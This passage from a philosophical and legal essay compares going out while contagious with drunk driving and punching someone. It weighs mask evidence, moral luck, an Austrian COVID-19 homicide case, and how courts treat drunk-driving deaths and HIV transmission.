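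In *A Framework for Personal Respiratory Ethics*, Goddard (2023) reviews the six studies he found of infected people wearing masks. The four laboratory studies measured how much virus or bacteria people breathed or coughed out. In one, cloth and surgical masks cut the amount of coronavirus by 48 per cent in fine droplets and 77 per cent in coarse ones. The two randomised trials followed the families of people who had fallen ill. In one, family members of patients who actually wore their masks had a 78 per cent lower risk of respiratory illness than family members of patients who didn't, but patients who follow instructions may also be more careful in other ways. The other trial found no difference, but it ended early with too few participants to settle the question.

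Goddard concludes that these studies leave no doubt that a mask can greatly reduce what an infected person gives off. That is fair, but the studies don't show how many infections a mask prevents in a shop. Ying and O'Clery's simulation doesn't settle the number either. They describe 0.17 as the amount by which masks reduce the risk, then use it as the amount of risk that remains, so it is unclear whether they mean that masks prevent 17 per cent of infections or 83 per cent. Spelman relies on a study finding that COVID-19 cases grew more slowly in states that required masks. Those states may also have taken other precautions, so this too is only moderate evidence.

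Halving is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one. It may not lower Mason's figures much, because English shops required masks during the winter the high estimate comes from. If most of those infected shoppers wore masks, the table understates the danger from an unmasked shopper.

Goddard also argues that the duty to take precautions should grow with the chance of being infectious. Covering a cough is enough when illness is unlikely, but someone who is clearly ill should stay at home. A mask suits the cases in between, such as when someone has a scratchy throat and isn't sure whether they are ill. The table supports this, since in January 2021 a shopper who knew he was infected was more than 50 times as dangerous as one with no symptoms. Even if a mask halved the risk he posed, he would still be more dangerous than Doug.

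### Infections further down the chain

Spelman gives two reasons why unmasked shopping is worse than drunk driving. One is that drunk drivers mainly endanger themselves, since 61 per cent of those killed in drunk-driving crashes in 2018 were the drunk drivers. The proportion was the same in 2024. Masks, by contrast, mainly protect other people, according to the CDC guidance of October 2020. A selfish person therefore has a reason to stay sober at the wheel but little reason to wear a mask, and Spelman thinks only a law will change his mind.

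This is a good argument for having a law, but it doesn't make Mason's conduct worse than Doug's. The danger Doug poses to a pedestrian doesn't depend on the danger he poses to himself.

Spelman's other reason is that infections multiply. He imagines that drunk drivers' victims catch a disease that turns them into drunk drivers too. A single drunk driver could then kill thousands. In *Mask-Less Shopping Is Like Drunk Driving. We Should Outlaw It*, a handout on the same argument, he calls the threat from drunk drivers linear and the threat from unmasked shoppers exponential.

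Infections do multiply in this way, but someone further down the chain might have caught the virus anyway. In *A Scalar Approach to Vaccination Ethics*, Kraaijeveld, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) list both considerations among eight factors that affect how strong a reason people have to get vaccinated for the sake of others. In one example, Jackie gets vaccinated to protect her Uncle G, who sees so many infected people that he will catch the virus whatever she does. Her motive is admirable, but they think she has less reason to get vaccinated than if it could keep him well.

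We can combine the two effects. Suppose each infected person infects one other on average, and everyone in the chain has a one in five chance of catching the virus that winter anyway. The man Mason infects then counts as 0.8 of an extra infection. The next person counts as 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, because her infection is extra only if both of them would otherwise have avoided the virus. The whole chain adds up to 4 extra infections. If the chance of catching the virus anyway is one in two, the sum is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which comes to 1, so the two effects cancel out. If the chance is nine in ten, the total is about 0.1.

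Counting onward infections could therefore multiply Mason's risk by four or reduce it to almost nothing, depending on how widely the virus is already spreading. Infections grow exponentially only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. Kraaijeveld and colleagues also suggest that people are less responsible for infections far down the chain, partly because those infected could easily have caught the virus through a different chain.

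The excuse that the victim would have caught the virus anyway is limited, first, by timing. Ward and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed 17 per cent of the people aged 75 and over who caught it at the peak, early in 2021, but only 0.7 per cent of those who caught it in February 2023. An old man who was certain to catch it eventually would have been far less likely to die if he had caught it two years later. Second, the excuse depends on other people's carelessness. In the earlier example, Bob breaks a man's kneecap that Peter would otherwise have broken, and few people would accept Peter's plans as a defence. If everyone in the shop reasons as Bob might, they will all go unmasked, and each can truthfully say that his own mask would have made little difference.

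### Measured against a punch

The punch in the opening example caused a stranger a week of pain. To compare the other cases with it, suppose that a road death takes away 40 years of life and a death from COVID-19 takes away ten, since most of its victims are old. Suppose also that a non-fatal infection means a week in bed, and that a day of pain or illness is as bad as a lost day of life. These assumptions are crude, and the last one probably makes the punch look worse than it is.

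Doug's trip takes an average of about 20 minutes of life from other people on the low estimate and about 13 hours on the high one, not counting the harm to people he injures but doesn't kill. Mason's trip in January 2021 takes between about a minute and two hours, and the trip by the shopper who knows he is infected takes between one hour and four days. If onward infections multiply the infected shopper's total by four, the high estimate rises to about 17 days, more than the loss from two punches.

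An ordinary punch therefore does more harm than an average drunk journey, because it nearly always lands, whereas nearly all drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. Levitt and Porter estimated that drunk drivers cost other people at least 30 cents a mile, with a life valued at $3 million. At that rate Doug's ten miles cost others about $3, roughly what he saved on delivery. A higher value for a life would raise the cost in proportion, but it is still surprisingly close to the benefit that Spelman calls trivial.

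People who think one drunk journey is as serious as a punch can't be relying on the journey's average harm. They may be thinking of how terrible the harm is when it happens, or of the habit, since driving drunk every weekend for ten years has a far higher expected harm than doing it once.

### Since 2020

Spelman said that his conclusion might change if quick, cheap tests or effective vaccines arrived, or if the population reached herd immunity. Tests and vaccines both arrived, but the vaccines did less than many people hoped to stop the virus from spreading. Kraaijeveld and colleagues report that vaccinated people who catch it pass it on at similar rates to unvaccinated people, although Moore and colleagues found that unvaccinated patients had about 20 per cent higher odds of infecting a contact than patients who had received three doses. The vaccines were much better at preventing severe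 illness, and they let vulnerable people protect themselves without relying on Mason.

Partly as a result, infection became much less deadly. Ward and colleagues estimate that 0.97 per cent of infections in England were fatal in January 2021, 0.06 per cent in April 2022 and 0.10 per cent in February 2023. The survey behind these figures ended in March 2023, so the rate may have changed since.

At the February 2023 fatality rate, every shopper's chance of killing someone is about a tenth of the figure in the table. Even if as many people were infected as in January 2021, Mason's risk would be between one in 500,000 and one in 50 million, which is closer to a sober driver's than to Doug's. A shopper who knows he is infected still has a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 900,000, about the same as a drunk driver. The comparison with drunk driving is therefore still good for people who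 go out knowing they have COVID-19, though the risk depends heavily on whom they meet. In February 2023 the disease killed about one in 150 infected people aged 75 and over, but only about one in 27,000 of those aged 25 to 44.

The case for masks rests on the burden on hospitals as well as the danger to strangers. Rulli and Wendler, in *COVID-19*, argue that people should avoid catching the virus themselves, because doctors and nurses have a duty to treat them and a crowded hospital may have to turn others away. They compare this to hikers, who shouldn't enter very dangerous terrain if rescuers will have to come after them. Their argument requires a high chance of needing help and a heavy burden on those who give it. Both have shrunk. About one infection in 30 led to a hospital admission in January 2021, compared with about one in 210 by February 2023.

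Drunk driving has not become safer in the same way. Deaths in drunk-driving crashes rose to 13,599 in 2021, and the 11,904 deaths in 2024 still exceeded the total for the year Spelman used.

### Cars and influenza

AIER's essay against Frieden rejects the idea that deadly risks must be stopped. Cars kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. The essay's author has argued for nearly a decade that manufacturers should build no vehicle capable of more than 25 miles an hour, which would prevent almost all of those deaths and only make some journeys longer. Few people want this. Before COVID-19, respiratory infections killed about 2.5 million people a year, and even a common cold can kill someone who is very old or has a weak immune system. If Frieden were right, the essay argues, people would have to wear masks forever, and perhaps eventually hazmat suits.

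This is a fair criticism of Frieden's remark, because he didn't say how likely an unmasked person was to kill anyone. Calling the virus "deadly" isn't enough, because driving is deadly too. Spelman uses speed limits to make the same point against the standard argument for masks.

But people can accept cars without accepting every way of driving them. Societies that allow 70 miles an hour on a highway also arrest Doug for driving drunk, because it adds much more danger for very little benefit. Fast travel benefits nearly everyone a great deal, whereas Mason gains only a few minutes of comfort by going unmasked. The essay also lists fast food and cigarettes among the risks that Americans tolerate, but these mainly harm the people who choose them. Spelman points out that the law often steps in when the harm falls on others, as with smoking in bars and on planes.

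People may also be wrong to tolerate a risk. The essay's author plainly thinks they are wrong to tolerate the risk from cars, since he has spent years arguing for slower ones. Someone who agrees with him could conclude that society should do more about both cars and infections.

The worry that we would have to wear masks permanently is a better objection, and the risk figures partly support it. When few people are infected, a shopper with no symptoms is about as dangerous as a sober driver, and nobody asks sober drivers to stay off the road. The figures do not support the same conclusion about a man who goes to a crowded shop with a fever. Asking him to stay at home for a few days, or to wear a mask if he has to go out, demands far less than asking him to wear a hazmat suit.

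## Does it matter whether the harm came about?

Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, and most people who go out with an infection kill nobody. The few who do kill somebody may have been no more careless than the rest. In his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel imagines a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child runs out, he will at most feel bad about not having the brakes checked, though he was just as negligent. Nagel makes the same point about a drunk man whose car swerves onto the pavement. If somebody is standing there, he is to blame for a death and will probably face a manslaughter charge, but if nobody is, he has committed a far less serious offence.

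**Moral luck** occurs when moral judgment seems to depend on things outside a person's control, such as whether a child runs into the road. In *What the problem of moral luck can teach us about lockdown rule-breakers*, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp (2020) applies the problem to the first British lockdown. Lucky Linda and Unlucky Ulla both carry the virus without knowing it, and both deliberately break the travel rules by driving several hundred miles to visit their fathers in care homes. The police stop Linda and fine her, but she infects nobody. Ulla infects her father, the virus spreads through the home, and several people die. Crisp expects most people to blame Ulla much more than Linda, and he expects Ulla to be racked with guilt while Linda feels only a twinge of regret.

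If exposing someone to a serious risk can wrong them, both women wronged the people they visited. The dispute is about whether the deaths make Ulla more to blame.

### The neighbour on the landing

Austrian courts spent almost two years on a real case of this kind. In December 2021 a woman in the province of Carinthia fell ill with a high fever. Her doctor said that he gave her a rapid test, which was positive, and that she told him she certainly wouldn't let herself be locked up. According to the Swiss news site Bluewin, she ignored her quarantine and talked to people without a mask. A neighbour who was having chemotherapy for cancer caught COVID-19 and died of the pneumonia it caused.

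The neighbour's son and daughter-in-law testified that the woman spoke briefly with the neighbour on the landing of their apartment block on 21 December. The son said she looked very ill and told him it was only the flu when he asked whether she had coronavirus, The Irish Times reported. The woman denied the meeting. She told the court that she had been too ill that day to get out of bed or talk, and that she had believed she had bronchitis, which she got every winter. But at a hearing that April, she had said that she saw the neighbour's wife that day and that the neighbour might have been standing behind his wife. *Covidistan Reprise*, a post on a blog hostile to pandemic rules, translates the report of that hearing from the newspaper *Kleine Zeitung*.

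In July 2023 the state court in Klagenfurt convicted her of intentionally endangering people through a communicable disease and gave her a three-month suspended sentence. It acquitted her of grossly negligent homicide because it had doubts about who infected the man. Prosecutors appealed, and the higher regional court in Graz ordered a new trial on that charge, finding that the first court hadn't properly examined the chains of infection.

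At the new trial a virologist compared samples from the two neighbours and found an almost perfect genetic match, which he said was very rare because coronaviruses change so quickly. The defence lawyer answered that the virus might have spread via a door handle or in some other way. One would also expect a close match if both neighbours had caught the virus from the same third person, so the evidence about the landing mattered too. On 12 September 2024 the judge, Sabine Götz, convicted the woman, then 54. She received a four-month suspended sentence and an 800-euro fine, according to ABC News' *Austrian woman is found guilty of fatally infecting her neighbor with COVID-19*.

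Götz told her that she was sorry for her personally and that "something like this has probably happened hundreds of times". She said the woman was unlucky that an expert had traced this infection to her with near certainty. If "something like this" means passing on a fatal infection, hundreds is far too low, since nearly everyone who dies of COVID-19 caught it from somebody. *Corona-Sünder*, an Austrian law article from 2021, had predicted few convictions because courts would rarely be able to show that one person's misconduct had made another ill.

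In May 2025 the Graz court reversed that verdict and found her not guilty of homicide, according to a report by the Austrian broadcaster ORF that the same blog translates in *Covid is (not) a Bioweapon*. The court accepted that she had met the neighbour twice while contagious, each time for a few minutes in a confined space without a proper mask. At the first meeting she didn't yet know she was infected, but by the second she did, because she was under an isolation order. An expert could not establish that the man caught the virus at the second meeting, so the court could not convict her of killing him by meeting him when she knew she was infected. Her conviction for endangering people stands, with a four-month suspended sentence, and the ruling is final.

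The ruling raises the problem of moral luck unusually clearly. If the man caught the virus at the earlier meeting, the later one did him no harm, but if he caught it at the later one, he died because of a few minutes' conversation. Her decision to stand there talking to him, knowing what she knew, was the same either way. Anyone who thinks that results add to blame must say she deserves much more or much less blame for that conversation depending on a date nobody will ever discover. Blame often does depend on facts nobody can find out, such as which of two gunmen fired the fatal shot, but it is hard to see what we would learn about her from the date.

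Endangerment, the offence that survived, doesn't depend on luck in this way. In another Austrian case, published on the legal website Jusline, prosecutors charged a woman with an act that was *apt* to spread COVID-19, so they didn't have to prove that anyone had caught it. Someone in Linda's position can therefore be punished more severely than someone in Ulla's. According to the German broadcaster DW, in July 2020 a Klagenfurt court gave a woman a six-month suspended sentence and an 800-euro fine for going unmasked to a post office inside a supermarket after testing positive. She said she was sending money to relatives in Bosnia to buy medicine for her granddaughter. Her sentence was two months longer than the one Götz imposed for a death, though judges weigh many other things and comparing two sentences proves little.

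### Blaming only the choice

Crisp thinks we should blame Linda and Ulla equally. He relies on what Adam Smith called an "equitable maxim", that people can fairly be blamed for their intentions but not for results they couldn't control. If two people shoot at an elected leader and a bird deflects one of the bullets, Crisp holds that they are equally guilty.

The Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford took the same view of a ship owner who sends out a ship he has reason to think is unseaworthy. Clifford wrote that a safe voyage would have reduced the owner's guilt "not one jot". The Prindle Institute (2020), an American ethics centre, used his example against people who saw friends during lockdown and thought it didn't matter because nobody fell ill. Alexander and Ferzan's theory of culpability has the same implication, since it bases blame on the risk people choose to take and their reasons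 for taking it.

Neither Linda nor Ulla was trying to endanger anyone, so Crisp is using "intend" loosely. Both decided to risk other people's lives. If each had asked a friend for advice the night before, the friend would have had to tell them the same thing. Nothing Ulla decided afterwards was worse than anything Linda decided.

Crisp also tries to explain away the feeling that Ulla is worse. He imagines a man who slowly and carefully backs his car out of a neighbour's drive and kills a toddler who appears from the shrubbery. Smith thought a decent driver would feel "piacular, though not guilty", meaning that they would feel a need to atone. Crisp traces this feeling to ancient ideas of pollution, such as the Old Testament rules requiring a sacrifice from anyone who had touched a corpse. He concludes that the driver can feel deep sorrow but need not feel guilty or atone, and that Ulla should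 feel guilty only for the risk she took.

The history supports little of this, because a feeling that began in ritual can still be a sensible response to having killed a child. The argument that the two women made the same choice is much stronger and doesn't depend on the history.

Results can still matter as evidence when we don't know how careless somebody was. Suppose half the people who visit care homes during an outbreak are careful, with a one in 100 chance of infecting someone, and half are careless, with a one in ten chance. If all we know about a visitor is that she infected someone, the odds are ten to one that she was careless. If she infected nobody, the chance that she was careless falls only from 50 to about 48 per cent. So it is reasonable to suspect Ulla more than Linda until we learn what each did. But once we know they did the same thing, the deaths are no further evidence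 of how careless Ulla was.

### Letting the result count

Crisp considers the opposite answer, that we should trust our feelings, give up the maxim and accept that people must answer for what they cause, however unfair that is. He objects that we rely on the maxim whenever we excuse someone who caused harm entirely innocently, like the man backing out of the drive.

That objection isn't decisive. Someone could hold that blame requires some fault, but that once there is a fault, the result helps settle how much blame is due. This view excuses the careful man in the drive and still blames Nagel's lorry driver more if he kills a child. But it also allows a small fault to bring enormous blame. A driver whose brake check was a week overdue could deserve more blame than a man who drove home very drunk and hit nothing, which is hard to believe.

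A better argument for letting results count is that the maxim would rule out too much blame. If it is unfair to blame Ulla for bad luck in how her trip turned out, it seems equally unfair to blame her for the bad luck that led to the trip. As Crisp says, neither woman would have driven if her father had lived nearby. He cites Nagel's example of Germans who left their country in the 1930s and found it far easier to stay morally untainted than those who remained. Nagel feared that if we discount everything that depends on luck, we will have almost nothing left to judge.

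Crisp accepts much of this. He ends by suggesting that we give up retribution and blame altogether, which is a lot to give up in order to treat two women alike. He suggests relying instead on benevolence, with much higher fines to deter people from breaking lockdown and laws that allow for unusual situations like Ulla's.

But a defender of the maxim doesn't have to treat luck in circumstances like luck in results. A woman whose father lives round the corner has not decided to drive across the country during an epidemic, even if she would have done so in Ulla's place, and we can't blame her for a decision she never made. Linda did make that decision. Luck in a person's circumstances affects which choices there are to judge, while luck in the result comes after the choice has been made. It may still be unfair that some people face harder choices than others, but that is a good reason to be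 lenient towards both Linda and Ulla, not to be harder on Ulla.

Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much people are to blame from how many things they are to blame for, and part of the disagreement may also come from confusing the two. Ulla is to blame for several deaths and Linda for none, so a complaint against Ulla can mention more, but it doesn't follow that she is a worse offender. Similarly, if two men each steal a wallet without looking inside, the one whose wallet contains ten banknotes is not ten times as bad as the one whose wallet contains a single note.

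### Punishment as a lottery

Even if Linda and Ulla deserve equal blame, there might be a case for punishing them differently. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the American philosopher David Lewis asked why courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder when only luck separates them. He tentatively suggested that the practice is a disguised lottery. Everyone who tries to kill receives the same penalty, a *risk* of severe punishment, and whether the victim dies decides who is punished severely. A court could run the lottery openly by making all the would-be killers draw straws. Lewis thought that if this would be fair because they all face the same odds, the disguised version might be fair too.

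Suppose that 1,000 people go shopping knowing that they are contagious, that each has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone, and that each deserves a day in prison. The state could imprison all of them for a day, or it could imprison only those who kill someone, on average one person, for 1,000 days (about two years and nine months). The average punishment is the same. Under the second method, the police don't need to find the others, and the expected punishment rises with the risk, because someone who takes ten times the risk is ten times as likely to be imprisoned.

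The lottery works badly for infections, though, because the punishment depends on more than whether someone dies. The Austrian woman was also unlucky that two samples survived for comparison and matched so closely, but lucky that nobody could say at which meeting the man caught the virus. If courts could trace only one such death in 1,000, they would have to sentence that one person to a million days in prison, or more than 2,700 years, to keep the average at one day for each person who took the risk. Under any sentence that a court would actually impose, nearly everyone who took the risk would escape with almost no punishment. An offence like endangerment, which punishes the risk directly, therefore seems much better suited to infection.

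Lewis's account also doesn't change how much blame anyone deserves, because a person who draws the short straw is no worse than the others. Someone who agrees with Crisp about blame could therefore accept the lottery. But the dead man's son could not use it to justify resenting his neighbour more than he would resent a contagious stranger who happened to infect nobody.

### What Ulla has to answer for

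A third view is that the deaths change what Ulla must do next. Tigard, in *Accepting Moral Luck and Taking Responsibility in Public Health Crises*, replies to Crisp that whether *others* may blame people for unintended results matters less than whether people should sometimes blame themselves. He draws on *agent-regret*, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for what people feel about harm they themselves have caused, as opposed to the regret of a bystander. Williams's example, like Nagel's, was a lorry driver who runs over a child, but Williams's driver was not at fault.

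Tigard points out that Linda and Ulla knew about the outbreak and the rules and chose to visit a home full of vulnerable people, whereas Williams's driver didn't know that the child was there and couldn't have stopped. He says that a fairer comparison would be with a lorry driver who goes out when children are unusually likely to run into the road.

He then imagines that Ulla shrugs off the deaths. We would find fault with her for that, and Tigard thinks this shows that morality covers what happens in the world as well as people's will. He would like people in her position to *take* responsibility, even when nobody is entitled to hold them responsible. In an example he takes from the philosopher Elinor Mason, Betty is late for an important lunch with her friend Amy because of an unforeseeable traffic jam. She could spend the lunch explaining why it wasn't her fault, but a good friend apologises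 anyway, because that shows she cares more about Amy than about proving her innocence. Similarly, a doctor can sit down with a patient harmed by staff shortages, explain what went wrong and promise to help put it right. The philosopher Susan Wolf called this generous readiness to own one's acts a "nameless virtue".

Tigard is right about the shrug, but it is a weaker objection to Crisp than he thinks. When Ulla shrugs off several deaths, she does something further, and someone who blames people only for their choices and attitudes can blame her for it. Linda may be just as callous, but she never has to show it, because nobody telephones her from the care home. Ulla gets that call through luck, and if she responded to it as she should, she would be no more to blame than Linda.

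Calling this a virtue may also be too weak. Williams's driver and Betty have done nothing wrong, so their apologies are a kind of generosity. Ulla took a risk she should not have taken, so the families of the dead can reasonably think she *owes* them an apology and an honest account of what she did. The families of the residents Linda visited may be owed an apology for the danger, but none of those residents died, so the families have no funeral costs.

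The loss has already happened, so if Ulla bears none of it, the families bear it all. They were unlucky too, and they weren't careless. That is a reason for Ulla to do or pay much more than Linda, though it may seem unfair when both made the same mistake. Where the loss is financial, society can spread it through insurance. Drivers already pay premiums that depend largely on the risk they pose, so a careless driver who hits nobody helps to pay for the damage done by one who does. There is no such arrangement for flu or COVID-19, partly because people rarely find out who infected them.

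### How people judge results

Psychologists have tested whether people judge by results, and *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Fiery Cushman (2008) ran the most influential experiments, using short stories that varied what a person wanted, what the person believed would happen and what actually happened. Participants judged how *wrong* an act was mainly by whether the person wanted and expected harm, whether or not any harm occurred. The result mattered far more when they judged how much *blame* or *punishment* the person deserved. Cushman proposed that judgments of wrongness use only a mental process that responds to the person's state of mind, while judgments of blame and punishment also use one that responds to who caused the harm.

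Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, in *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), also found that when the harm was severe, people judged the person more harshly because they inferred that he had been more negligent. Severe harm also increased the punishment directly, even after Kneer and Machery allowed for how negligent people thought he had been.

That inference is sometimes sound because bad results are evidence of carelessness, as the care-home visitors example shows. It is a mistake when the story already describes everything the person did. People may find it hard to tell these cases apart, since even a detailed story leaves gaps that they can fill with guesses.

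Kneer and Machery also asked people to judge a lucky and an unlucky person side by side. Most said the two were equally to blame and had acted equally wrongly, though judgments of punishment still depended more on the result. This casts doubt on Crisp's prediction, because he introduces Linda and Ulla together. Many people who read about both may agree with him that they deserve equal blame, and the strong feeling against Ulla may come mainly from people who have heard only about her.

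These findings can't show who is right about blame. A majority can be mistaken, and "blame" is ambiguous in these experiments, as "harmful" was in the studies of judges. Participants who give Ulla a high rating for blame may mean only that she caused several deaths, which Crisp wouldn't deny.

Research on how people make moral judgments can cast doubt on some of them. Kupfer and colleagues report that people distracted by another task judge accidental harm more harshly, even though they still recognise it as accidental, and that people who reason well tend to be more forgiving of it. If people blame others more for bad results when they have less chance to think, we have some reason to distrust that blame. But Kupfer and colleagues caution against assuming that everyone who judges by results is confused. Young children often do so even when they understand that the harm was unintended, perhaps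 because they think people should take more care. People aged about 60 to 90 also become harsher about accidents, partly because they see more negligence in them.

Courts usually judge one defendant while a dead man's family gives evidence, conditions that make results seem most important. Götz did compare the woman with all the others who had probably done the same thing, and Götz's sympathy suggests that the comparison affected how she saw the woman. It could not affect the charge, because homicide requires a death and the others had not come to court.

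## How the law treats blows, drunk driving and infection

Lawyers deal with the four questions raised by the opening example in separate proceedings. A civil court decides what damages an injured person can recover, and a criminal court decides what crime, if any, the person who hurt him is guilty of. A health officer can order someone to stay at home without either court finding that he did anything wrong. Intent matters most in the criminal court and hardly matters to the health officer's decision.

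### Paying for the injury

Courts should normally award Nell's stranger as much as Paul's for the same loss. One sentence of California's Civil Code makes people responsible both for their "willful acts" and for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The California Supreme Court applied that rule to infection in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc* (2023). *Coronavirus Negligence*, which the legal scholar Simana wrote early in the pandemic, quotes a Pennsylvania court that found in 1937 that catching a disease through someone's negligence was "no different from being struck with an automobile". A car crash is a better comparison for Nell's case than a punch.

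Paul would pay more than Nell if the court added punitive damages, but these don't always require a wish to hurt. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), Californian judges let the victim of a drunk driver ask for punitive damages, because someone who gets drunk knowing he will have to drive may show "a conscious disregard of the safety of others". Kate might be liable for them on the same reasoning, because she expected to make somebody ill.

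A victim who is hurt on purpose can nevertheless end up with less money. Liability insurance usually doesn't cover deliberate injuries, so Paul's stranger can collect only what Paul can pay, while someone hit by a careless driver can collect from an insurer.

Some compensation schemes don't depend on fault. Under California's workers' compensation system, an employer pays for injuries at work whether or not anyone was careless, and in return workers give up the right to sue for larger sums. If Carl's stranger had been the barman, he could have claimed compensation without accusing anyone, but he would have had to show that he caught the illness at work.

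### Drunk driving, with and without a crash

Doug, who drove over the limit to fetch his pizza, hit nobody, so nobody has a loss to sue him for. He has still committed a crime. If the police could arrest only those who crashed, nearly every drunk driver would escape arrest, and the penalty would do little to deter a driver who expects to get home safely. The police also couldn't prevent a collision by arresting Doug at the roadside.

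Because the limit is fixed, prosecutors also only have to prove that Doug drove with too much alcohol in his blood. They don't have to prove that he drove badly or realised he was unfit to drive. Some of the people they convict will have sincerely believed that they were safe. Alexander and Ferzan would excuse those people, but legislators have good reason not to, because an exception for confident drivers would cover some of the most dangerous ones.

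When a drunk driver kills someone, the driver's state of mind matters much more. On the night of 2 January 1979, Robert Watson drank a lot of beer in a bar in Redding, California. About an hour and a half after leaving, he ran a red light and skidded to a halt in the middle of the junction, just missing another car. He drove off at high speed, braked too late at another junction and hit a Toyota at about 70 miles an hour, where the limit was 35, killing its driver and her six-year-old daughter. Half an hour later his blood alcohol was 0.23 per cent.

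Prosecutors charged Watson with both vehicular manslaughter and second-degree murder. A magistrate and then a trial court rejected the murder charges, but a majority of the California Supreme Court restored them in *People v. Watson* (1981). Nobody alleged that Watson meant to kill. Vehicular manslaughter required gross negligence, which depends on whether a reasonable person in the driver's position would have been aware of the risk. Murder required malice, which a jury can infer if the driver actually knew he was endangering life and consciously disregarded the danger. So noticing a risk, as Sam did and Nell didn't, can make the difference between murder and manslaughter.

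California's legislators had tried other standards before settling on gross negligence by 1945. In 1935 they made ordinary negligence enough to convict a driver who killed someone. In 1941 they required wilful indifference or reckless disregard, so prosecutors had to show that the driver was aware of the risk. Prosecutors reported winning few convictions under this standard. Even if only people who notice a risk deserve punishment, as the awareness view holds, it is often very hard to prove what a driver noticed.

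The judges in Watson's case looked for the proof in his conduct. He had driven to the bar, so he must have known he would drive afterwards. He had almost hit one car and then sped up again. His long skid marks suggested he had seen the danger. The judges also presumed that he knew the hazards of drunk driving, a presumption that fits almost every adult who drinks. Chief Justice Rose Bird objected in her dissent that anyone who drove to a social event, had a few drinks and was involved in a fatal accident on the way home could now face a murder charge. The majority answered that they neither expected nor encouraged the routine use of such charges.

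Drivers have since gone to prison for murder on this basis. In *People v. Whitfield*, the California Supreme Court upheld the murder conviction of a drunk driver who argued that the jury should have been told to consider whether he was unconscious when he killed someone. The jury could have convicted him of gross vehicular manslaughter while intoxicated instead. The California Court of Appeal describes a man who ran three red lights with four children in his car, hit a pickup truck at 70 miles an hour and killed one of the children.

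If the Toyota had reached the junction a few seconds later, prosecutors could not have charged Watson with killing anyone. The criminal law therefore gives results a weight that Crisp thinks they should not have when we assign blame.

### Infection as a crime

In 1886 Judge Dixon of New Jersey told a grand jury in Paterson that a man who knows he is carrying a contagious disease and "recklessly exposes the health and lives of others" is a criminal. The jurors could indict him for manslaughter if somebody died, and as a public nuisance for going into the streets or public halls even if nobody fell ill. *Personal Responsibility in Contagious Diseases*, an article that reported the charge that June, also quotes a legal treatise, under which a sick man commits no crime by lying ill in his own house but does if he carries the infection into the public way. Dixon thus treated the danger as one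 offence and a death as a graver one, much as the law now does with drunk driving.

English judges took a narrower view two years later. A man named Clarence knew he had gonorrhoea when he had sex with his wife, but she didn't. She caught it, and a jury convicted him of inflicting grievous bodily harm. Nine of the 13 judges who heard his appeal voted to quash the conviction. One of them, Mr Justice Stephen, contrasted the "immediate and necessary connection" between a blow and a wound with the "uncertain and delayed" way infection does its damage. Many people would still draw some line between punching and infecting, but Stephen's line depends on timing and probability rather than intent, so it would also have protected a husband who infected his wife out of spite. The majority also relied on the idea that a wife could not refuse her husband, which English judges have since abandoned.

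The Court of Appeal's *R v Dica* (2004) rejected Stephen's distinction. By then judges had accepted that a person can inflict serious harm without touching anyone, for example by causing psychiatric illness. The court reasoned that infecting someone could therefore count as inflicting harm too. Mohammed Dica had known since 1995 that he had HIV. He had unprotected sex with two women, and both became infected. They said he had never told them he had HIV. The prosecution alleged that he was reckless, not that he wanted to infect them, and recklessness was enough for the offence.

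The court still quashed his convictions and ordered a retrial, because the trial judge had refused to let the jury consider whether the women had consented. Intent makes a large difference here, because someone can't consent in law to another person deliberately giving them a serious disease, but they can consent to the risk of catching one. The judges gave the example of a Roman Catholic couple, one of whom has HIV, who both know the danger and whose consciences forbid condoms. They thought prosecuting the couple would be as odd as prosecuting a parent who kisses a contagious child goodnight and falls ill.

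The Court of Appeal next considered what counts as consent in *R v Konzani (Feston)* (2005). The defendant admitted that he had recklessly infected three women, but his lawyers argued that anyone who agrees to unprotected sex accepts everything that may follow. One of the women had joked after they first slept together, "I hope you haven't got any disease", and he had answered, "Don't be stupid." The judges upheld his convictions and ten-year sentence. They distinguished *running* a risk from *consenting* to it, and held that a woman can't give informed consent to a danger her partner has hidden from her. Davis makes a similar point about shoppers and the man who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood, although Konzani's partners could also complain that he knew something they didn't.

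None of this would affect Kate or Sam much, because a week of flu isn't grievous bodily harm and the English offence that covers lesser injuries requires an assault. Paul's punch is an assault but breathing in a bar isn't, so at this level of injury English criminal law treats a blow and an infection very differently, even when the victims suffer equally.

### Objections to prosecuting people with HIV

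Charities told the judges in Dica's case that people can't be expected to negotiate calmly in the bedroom, that people who disclose their HIV can face serious consequences, and that fear of prosecution might keep people from seeking advice. The charities thought prosecutors should act, if at all, only against people who infected others deliberately. The British government had proposed the same limit in 1998. The judges replied that only Parliament could impose it. They also quoted the Cambridge lawyer John Spencer, who argued that infecting an unsuspecting person through a risk one could easily have reduced is "both needless and callous".

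In *Knowledge, Autonomy and Consent*, a 2005 article on Konzani's case, Weait argues that the courts have made it legally dangerous to find out that one is infected. Only people who know they have HIV can be convicted under these rulings, so someone can avoid the risk of prison by not getting tested. Someone who fears he has just exposed a partner may also keep quiet, because warning her would amount to a confession, and she then misses the emergency drugs that could stop the virus taking hold. And people may come to assume that a partner who says nothing is uninfected.

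Weait gives no figures for how many people avoid tests for these reasons, and anyone who might have HIV also has a powerful reason to find out, since treatment can save their life. The argument about warnings is stronger, because the person who has to give the warning gains nothing by it. Weait also asks where a duty to disclose would stop. A passenger with flu on a transatlantic flight may know that some people nearby are old or have weak immune systems, and they haven't given informed consent either. Weait means this as a reason against the ruling, but someone who thinks Sam wrongs the people in the bar could accept the comparison and say only that flu is too minor for a criminal court.

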